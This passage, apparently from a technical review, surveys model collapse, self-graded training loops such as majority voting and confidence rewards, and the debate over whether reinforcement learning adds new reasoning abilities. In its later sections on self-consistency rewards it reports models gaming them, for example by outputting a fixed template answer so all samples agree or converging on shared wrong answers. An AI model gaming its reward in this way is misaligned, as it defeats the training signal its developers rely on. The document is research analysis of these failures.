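The first premise is true of the loop by design, and the second is true of any sample. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 phrases has a 37% chance of not including it. A rare but correct method can disappear from the training data in the same way. The loss of hard problems is a similar effect.

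The third premise is the weak one, because the mathematical proof assumes that each generation is trained only on data from the previous one. In the checked loop, the questions come from outside, and the check adds information about which answers are right.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on the previous generation's continuations of Wikipedia text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

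In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Error on real test stories rose when the researchers replaced the old text with each generation's output, but stayed level or fell when they kept all of the original data and added each generation's output to it.

Their analysis of a linear model explains the difference. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. A larger dataset alone isn't enough, because the error still grows without limit, though slowly, if each round uses a dataset as large as the accumulated one but entirely synthetic.

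This result requires keeping the original data in the training set, and it shows only that error stays bounded, not that the model improves. Image models in the same paper still got slowly worse when trained on accumulated data, losing details such as glasses from faces.

Selection by a check can produce improvement. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a model that labels examples wrongly with probability p. The check accepts correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. A new model trained on the accepted labels learns the right rule if

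$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

In the theorem, generated labels are useful for training when accepted correct labels outnumber accepted wrong ones. Without a check, this means fewer than 50% of the generated labels can be wrong. If the check accepts every correct label and 5% of wrong ones, the limit rises to 95%, so even a very poor generator can supply useful data. A problem on which 99% of answers are wrong still exceeds that limit. The theorem assumes two possible labels, a simple linear classifier, unlimited data and independent decisions by the check.

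Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that computes eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix. When the network gave a single answer, it was accurate to within 1% on 20% of matrices. Its 50 best candidates included an accurate answer 60% of the time, but the one it ranked highest was accurate only 19% of the time, so the network could not reliably pick out the accurate answer itself. Training on 10 million unchecked answers produced a worse network than the original, while training on answers selected by a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy.

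A stronger model is not necessarily better at checking answers. In news summarization, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but the Llama 2 summaries it selected were about as useful for training as randomly selected ones.

A consistent bias in the check matters more after many rounds than it does at first. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for a linear model that repeated filtering and retraining can bring early gains, but that they eventually move the model to the check's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is inaccurate, the gains level off or reverse. A stricter check changes how fast the model reaches the estimate, but the model still ends up there.

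## Training in which the model grades itself

In a closed loop, the model scores its own work, and no outside check corrects the scores. Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers, by contrast, add information to training that didn't come from the model. A closed loop would be valuable if it worked, because labels are expensive and people may not be able to label the work of a model that knows more than they do.

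The term "self-improvement" often covers much more than training in which the model grades itself. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count any automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it relies on teacher models or verifiers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, use a stricter definition, in which the model starts with a list of prompts without answers and must generate all solutions, feedback and scores itself.

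### Sources of the score

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several answers to a prompt and then, under different instructions, grades them. The grades determine which answers the next version learns to prefer. DeepSeek-V4 also grades its own answers, but rubrics and some human labels guide the grading.

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning (2025), needs no written judgement. The model answers a question N times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. As He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) set out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, an attempt with final answer a_i earns

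$$r_i=\mathbb{1}\big[a_i=\mathrm{mode}(a_1,\dots,a_N)\big]$$

Other methods reward the model's confidence. INTUITOR (2025) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, from a uniform distribution U:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. A position where all four were equally likely would score 0. If one token had a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the position would score 0.43. If those probabilities were 97% and 1%, it would score 2.08. The score doesn't depend on which token the model is sure of, or whether that token is right.

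R-Zero (2025) invents its tasks as well. It trains a questioner and a solver that start from the same base model. If p̂ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the questioner earns

$$r=1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. A question on which five of ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The solver then trains on the questions with its own majority answers as the key.

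Absolute Zero (2025) also has the model propose and solve its own tasks, but the tasks are about code, and software runs the code to validate each task and check each answer. Although people write none of the questions or labels, every reward depends on the result of running code, so the model still gets feedback from outside itself.

### Where an improvement could come from

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that reprocessing a model's outputs cannot create information that the model lacked. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model on its own grades can still help because a model can contain knowledge that it rarely expresses in its answers. Training can make this knowledge easier to reach, which reduces the computation needed later.

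One way to reach it is through checking, which is often easier than solving. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

J is average quality, such as the share of correct answers. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for the answers of the generator f after reweighting by the scores of the verifier g, for example by discarding any that g rejects. In a closed loop, f and g are the same model.

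Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, when it grades its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 17 points over the model's original accuracy. The gap would be zero if the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate. One round of training on the accepted answers can raise accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus whatever the model loses by imitating those answers imperfectly.

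Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, had each model verify its own answers, and measured how much accuracy rose when only the approved answers were kept. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point at every size tested, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for recognizing it. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9%, but keeping the answers it approved raised accuracy by 17 points. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, so checking a sudoku can still be hard for a particular model even though it takes much less computation than solving one.

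The gap also shrinks as the model trains on its own grades. On grade-school mathematics, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the smaller models, part of the first round's gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format. With the same verifier, the gap is smaller for stronger generators, probably because their mistakes are harder to spot.

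Huang and colleagues describe this process as sharpening, in which the model becomes more likely to produce the outputs it is most confident in. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40% and is the most likely one. A program that picks the most likely token at each position starts with A and misses it.

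If the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability for the whole answer, the best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.5, the exponent is 3, so three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 78%, 17% and 5%.

The number of samples sharpening needs depends on coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to its best answer. If that probability is 1%, the model needs about 100 samples to produce the answer once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with the average over prompts of one divided by this probability. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes use fewer samples.

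Whether the model's surest answer is a good one has to be tested, and the early evidence was favorable. Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most likely token at each step.

### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting rewards a model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose 40% of the model's answers to a question are right, 25% give the most common wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote. At β = 0.5, the best policy then gives the right answer 83% of the time.

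On another question, 30% of the answers are right, but 45% share the same error. The best policy raises that error's share to 86% and cuts the right answer's to 8%.

If 60% of the questions are of the first kind and 40% of the second, average accuracy rises from 36% to 53%. A benchmark would show a large improvement, even though the model now almost never gives the right answer to questions of the second kind. Further rounds make this worse, because each vote is more lopsided than the last.

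Votes over fewer samples are noisier. In the first example, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 18% of the time with 16 samples, compared with about 6% with 64. For the second question, taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

He et al. show that rewards based on confidence behave in much the same way. In their analysis, every method that takes its reward from the model's own outputs or probabilities converges toward sharpening the model's initial distribution. Sharpening works if the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly otherwise.

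### A controlled test on logic puzzles

In June 2026, Qi and colleagues measured how close a strictly closed loop comes to matching training with true labels. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

Google's Gemma 3 models wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. A solution counted as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reached a threshold, such as 60%, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts reached the same threshold. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the models to prefer the good solutions. For comparison, they replaced the models' verdicts with the answer key.

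The researchers also tried three more elaborate versions. In the first, the model revised its solutions after receiving its own verdict as feedback, and they trained it on pairs in which a revision changed the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct". In the second, they repeated the basic procedure for three rounds. In the third, they trained the model first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. All the other runs in this table used only the puzzles with two or three people.

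| Model and training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| 4B, own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| 4B, own feedback and revision | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| 4B, own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| 4B, own verdicts, easy then harder | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
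| 4B, true labels, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| 4B, true labels, easy then harder | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |
| 12B, before training | 77.7% | 51.9% | 24.4% | 47.5% |
| 12B, own feedback and revision | 84.8% | 58.7% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| 12B, true labels, one round | 86.8% | 60.3% | 27.0% | 53.6% |

The best closed loop gave the 4-billion-parameter model 62% of the gain from true labels over the same two stages. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy rose by 10 points with the model's own verdicts and by 18 with labels. Even the 44.8% is somewhat inflated, because it is the best result from four threshold settings. The others scored between 40.1% and 43.7%, and a truly closed loop has no labels to choose among them.

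Labels still helped after the model had trained on its own grades. One self-graded round followed by one round with the answer key reached 53.2%, while three self-graded rounds reached at most 44.1%.

The 12-billion-parameter model did much better, gaining 87% as much from its own feedback as from labels, and slightly more on the hardest puzzles. But its score of 53.6% with labels comes from only one round of training. A second round with labels added nearly 7 points for the smaller model, so the larger model's own feedback may also fall further short of what labels could achieve than the table suggests. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from 7.8% to at most 8.4% with its own feedback, compared with 12.5% with labels.

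Weak verification explains much of the difference. Qi and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter model 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions to judge. It accepted 26 correct and 21 wrong solutions, so keeping only those it accepted would raise the share of correct solutions from 50% to only 55%. After self-graded training, pass@1 rose but pass@32 hardly changed, which fits the sharpening account.

Gains were smaller when the researchers trained on 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and open-ended science questions:

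| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 90.6% |
| MATH-500 | 75.8% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% → 55.1% | 49.7% → 51.5% |
| Word problems with tables | 84.5% → 87.4% | 91.9% → 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% → 33.2% | 18.1% → 17.6% |

One likely reason is that a model struggles to tell a sound open-ended solution from a plausible but flawed one. The mismatch between the training prompts and the test questions could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

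### What happens over many rounds

Longer runs usually improve at first and then get worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Accuracy on MATH problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Over the same period, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

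Other runs peak at about the same point. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model gained 3.2 points in three rounds of self-training and a 7-billion-parameter one gained 5.3. The gains then leveled off or reversed. He and colleagues found a rise and then a fall with every self-supplied reward they tested. The timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial abilities than on the training settings.

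A model rewarded for agreement among its answers can easily maximize the reward by giving the same answer every time. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites earlier work in which long training on self-consistency taught reasoning models to ignore the question and output a fixed template answer. All the samples then agree, so every advantage is zero and the training loop has no signal to correct the error.

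But performance can also rise and then collapse when the model doesn't grade itself. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with an outside grader that marked the code as passing or failing. In a single run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Some of the damage in closed loops may therefore come from training too long on a narrow set of tasks, which an outside grader doesn't prevent.

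Even the early gains need careful measurement. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) applied a common test of new ability to Qwen3-8B without training it further. The test counts the problems that a model fails in all of its first 128 attempts but solves at least once in the next 128. The model appeared to gain 7 of 25 competition problems. Luck alone can produce such gains, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

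Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average rate of such gains was 18%, and the highest was 36%. Training on majority-vote answers gave rates of 36%, 17% and 19% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. By this measure, Xu and colleagues couldn't distinguish the trained models from the untrained one.

Average accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in the same three runs. Training on a similar number of answers from a stronger teacher raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points each time. On a separate set of 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty, majority-vote training made the model fail 88 problems that it had previously solved at least half the time, compared with about eight expected from measurement noise.

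Xu and colleagues also used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, as TTRL does. All three runs on the competition problems ended in endless repetition, after one, two or three updates. In the run that failed after two updates, the vote's accuracy on training questions rose from 77.9% to 85.1% before the second update, and the votes became more unanimous. But over the same period, the share of test answers that ran into the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, so the training signal gave no sign of the failure. These experiments used one model, three rounds and a small set of added weights, so they don't rule out better results from larger runs.

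### Conditions under which the loop lasts longer

The best results for closed loops come from short runs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average over ten mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 36.3% to 43.2%. Absolute Zero, which uses a code checker, reached 41.4%. Because both methods started from a base model, some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, as it did in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

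Self-graded training is safer on small, specialized sets of questions than on large ones. He et al. found that training on the small sets avoided collapse even when the model's initial majority answer to every question was wrong. They therefore recommend self-supplied rewards for adapting a model to a particular set of questions at test time.

Controlling which tasks enter training helps when the model invents its own. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. A gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and printed the same result twice. The reward for predicting was either a match with the true output or agreement among the model's own answers. Before training, the model answered correctly about 14% of the time.

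| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the true output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreement among its own answers | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

With the gate, the self-agreement reward worked almost as well as the true-output reward. Without it, the questioner produced programs whose output varied from run to run, which made even the true-output reward uninformative. The solvers rewarded for self-agreement agreed almost completely on wrong answers within about 200 steps.

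This second kind of collapse happened faster when the questioner had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the questioner writing cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer, whether or not it was correct.

Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement got worse even in a toy language where every program has exactly one result, so ambiguous programs can't fully explain the decline. These solvers fell from 53% to 38% or 18%, while solvers rewarded for the true result stayed near their starting level. When the gate let through just 5% of the Python programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy on separate tests held steady until that share was much larger.

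The gate runs code, so these loops still rely partly on a signal from outside the model. Because the gate only checks questions, it may be easier to set up than an answer grader in fields without answer keys, though it would still need some outside way to tell well-posed questions from bad ones. Yu and colleagues found that most self-play research stays in fields with checkable answers, so there is little evidence on whether such gates would work elsewhere.

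A loop can also stop before it does harm. Wang and colleagues train a small model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict:

$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1})$$

Here ℓ̄ is the small model's average prediction error per token, and D_t is the text from round t. When C_t is near zero, the new round contains little that wasn't in the previous one. In six self-training methods, some of which used outside checks, C_t fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. This was less than one percentage point below the accuracy of the best checkpoint selected using test labels.

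This measure tracks novelty, so a round full of new kinds of mistakes would also score well. Developers can use it to detect when the loop has run out of new material, but not to generate more. When Wang and colleagues added outside examples resembling the problems the model got wrong, its average mathematics score rose from 53.6% to 55.7%.

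## The argument that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities

Training on a model's own grades can only bring out what the model already contains. Some researchers think that training on correct grades does much the same. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook for practitioners, puts this view in a chapter title: "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand." The argument has three steps:

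1. If a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, the problem is within its ability. So pass@k at large k shows what a model can do at all.
2. At large k, base models match or beat the versions trained from them.
3. So training adds no new abilities and only sharpens existing ones.

### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME. They also tested two coding models and one that reasons about images.

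The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The coding and image models showed the same pattern, although they had gone through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

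The curves cross because training moves problems in both directions. On Minerva, training raised the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, but also the number it never solved. Two invented problems show the effect:

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

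At a 2% success rate, most groups of eight contain no correct answer, so training rarely reinforces a solution to B. Meanwhile, updates from A change weights that the model also uses for B.

With many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On grade-school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved, and for 23 of 25 with the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These checks make guessing an unlikely explanation for the grade-school results, but six AIME problems are too few to show whether the same is true for hard problems.

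Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, like the base model's own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already have written them. But the test covered only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. In an answer of 6,500 tokens, 20 tokens with a probability of 5% each raise the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model's chance of choosing all 20 is about 1 in 10²⁶.

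In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Lower randomness in the trained model's outputs explained only part of the loss. When the researchers raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's randomness, it still did worse than the base model at large k. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

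Later studies have found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved each one within 64 attempts, though this was a fairly easy test because its average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%. Yue and colleagues had suggested that training over many turns in an environment might give different results, but in Microsoft's later experiment with business tasks, the number of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts stayed about the same.

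### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might do it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards, some of which had nothing to do with correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
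| The model's majority answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the ability behind that gain must have come from earlier training. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this change alone would have added at most 11.5 points, only about half of the coin-toss gain.

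Researchers still dispute how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 10% gets no further upward push after it reaches 12%, while a token at 90% can never reach the limit because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Random upward pushes therefore favor what the model already does often. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

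A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. With those rewards, the model exceeded its best-of-16 score from before training.

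Memorization can't be the whole explanation either, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They compared a saved version of the open model OLMo-2 from the end of pre-training with one from early in mid-training. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Individual runs varied widely, and the best run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80%.

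In the same study, two versions of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% accuracy, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Mid-training seems to give models abilities that ordinary tests don't detect and that reinforcement learning can bring out.

The results depend strongly on the model family. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo-2 and sometimes made them worse, although *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains for Llama on two kinds of logic task. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's training data ended. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. If a better prompt would have raised the starting score, part of the reported gain came from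 fixing a poor test setup.

These experiments show that a large gain on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of a new ability. But the results on new arithmetic and AIME 2025 suggest that correct rewards do add something more.

### Counting only sound solutions

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model guesses the right one 1% of the time, 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including it. A high pass@k score can therefore result from good guessing rather than an ability to solve the problem.

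Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times.

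The base model caught up with the trained model by the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found. When only sound solutions counted, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the training problems having only whole-number answers, while many of Minerva's answers are free-form.

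They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can favor sound reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other attempts reason unsoundly and reach it 5% of the time. The average reward is 0.135. In a large group, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of +2.24 and unsound ones −0.25. Unsound attempts that happen to reach the right answer still get a positive advantage, but they are too rare to make the average for unsound attempts positive. The proof requires only that sound reasoning reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

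This pressure stops when every answer in a group is correct. After 400 steps in a repeat of the DAPO training, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but typically only about 70% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. Problem difficulty also seems to matter. In tests by Yu and colleagues, reasoning often lost its influence on the answer, but on the hardest MATH problems its causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

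The weak point in the AIME comparison is the model that checked the reasoning, which might be biased toward the trained model's style or miss mistakes that training has made harder to detect. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the checker's verdicts by hand, and two other results don't depend on the checker. Fine-tuning the base model on the trained model's solutions nearly reproduced the trained model's single-attempt accuracy. Two 7-billion-parameter models also solved more competitive programming problems after reinforcement learning, even at large k, and the tests for these problems make guessing very hard. For one of the two models, the difference came only from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for other coding models, so the result depends on the model, the training and the problems.

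### One success in a million

Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, and the base model gets each one right 50% of the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each choice to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability is debatable.

One view is that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, because the base model could already make each of these choices and training only made the right ones more common. On this view, anyone with enough computing power and a way to check the results could have found a solution without the training.

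The other answer is that the trained model has gained a new ability. A base model that succeeds once in a million attempts has about a 0.02% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model is almost certain to succeed. By the measure the argument relies on, this would count as a new ability. Calling the task possible for the base model also makes "possible" nearly meaningless, because a language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including every correct proof. Yue and colleagues recognize this problem and rely on 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

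The second answer is more useful, because what people can get from a model depends on how many attempts they can make and check. On this view, sharpening each choice can give the model a new ability on the task as a whole. Evidence that training sharpens choices also doesn't rule out other effects.

Training directly on the 20-choice task would fail, since almost every group of answers would contain only failures. But the model succeeds 3% of the time on a task with five such choices, so 22% of groups of eight include a success. The model could learn from these shorter tasks, and if the improvement carried over, it would succeed at the longer task often enough to train on it.

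### Longer solutions from known skills

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested almost exactly this. They pre-trained small models on artificial arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, so they knew what the models had seen. They then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

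Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Those gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce these gains.

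This helps explain the conflicting results. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble text that models have already seen in large amounts, so reinforcement learning can add little to what a base model achieves with many attempts. It can add more on problems just beyond the base model's reach, but only if pre-training has covered some of the basics. When the researchers moved the same arithmetic to a different kind of story, reinforcement learning failed if that kind had made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but worked if it had made up 1%.

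Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that combining known skills in this way is itself a new skill. In their experiments, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine basic skills it already had. According to a summary of the work, supervised fine-tuning did not teach this, and the lead at large k of the model trained with reinforcement learning grew on difficult problems even where it shrank on easy ones.

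Other controlled studies support this conclusion. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model learned simple rules for rewriting symbols and was then trained with a reward for only the final answer. It solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning helped early on but then leveled off. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had seen in training and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

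Larger models show related gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. These are average accuracies, so they show that the skill extends to longer chains but not that the base model lacked it.

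Training a model on separate skills often does not teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on those skills less reliably improves performance on combined tasks. Models seem to learn to combine skills when the training tasks require it.

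Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman's *Select and Improve* (2026) shows a limit on the new abilities that reinforcement learning produces. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles either by working forward from the start or backward from the result. They then used reinforcement learning on two types of longer puzzles, one suited to each method.

| Methods taught before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterward |
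|---|---|
| Forward only | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | At least 95% |

When the model had both methods available, it learned which one to use for each type of puzzle. When it had only one, it got better at the puzzles suited to that method but did not discover the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard longer chains of reasoning as an improvement to a known strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call such combinations new skills. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what counts as new.

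Longer training might also produce more discoveries. Liu, Diao and colleagues tested this in 2025 in a project called ProRL. They suspected that earlier runs had covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues measured a steady fall in pass@256, which suggests that more steps on a narrow set of problems would not be enough.

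### What changes at 4% of the tokens

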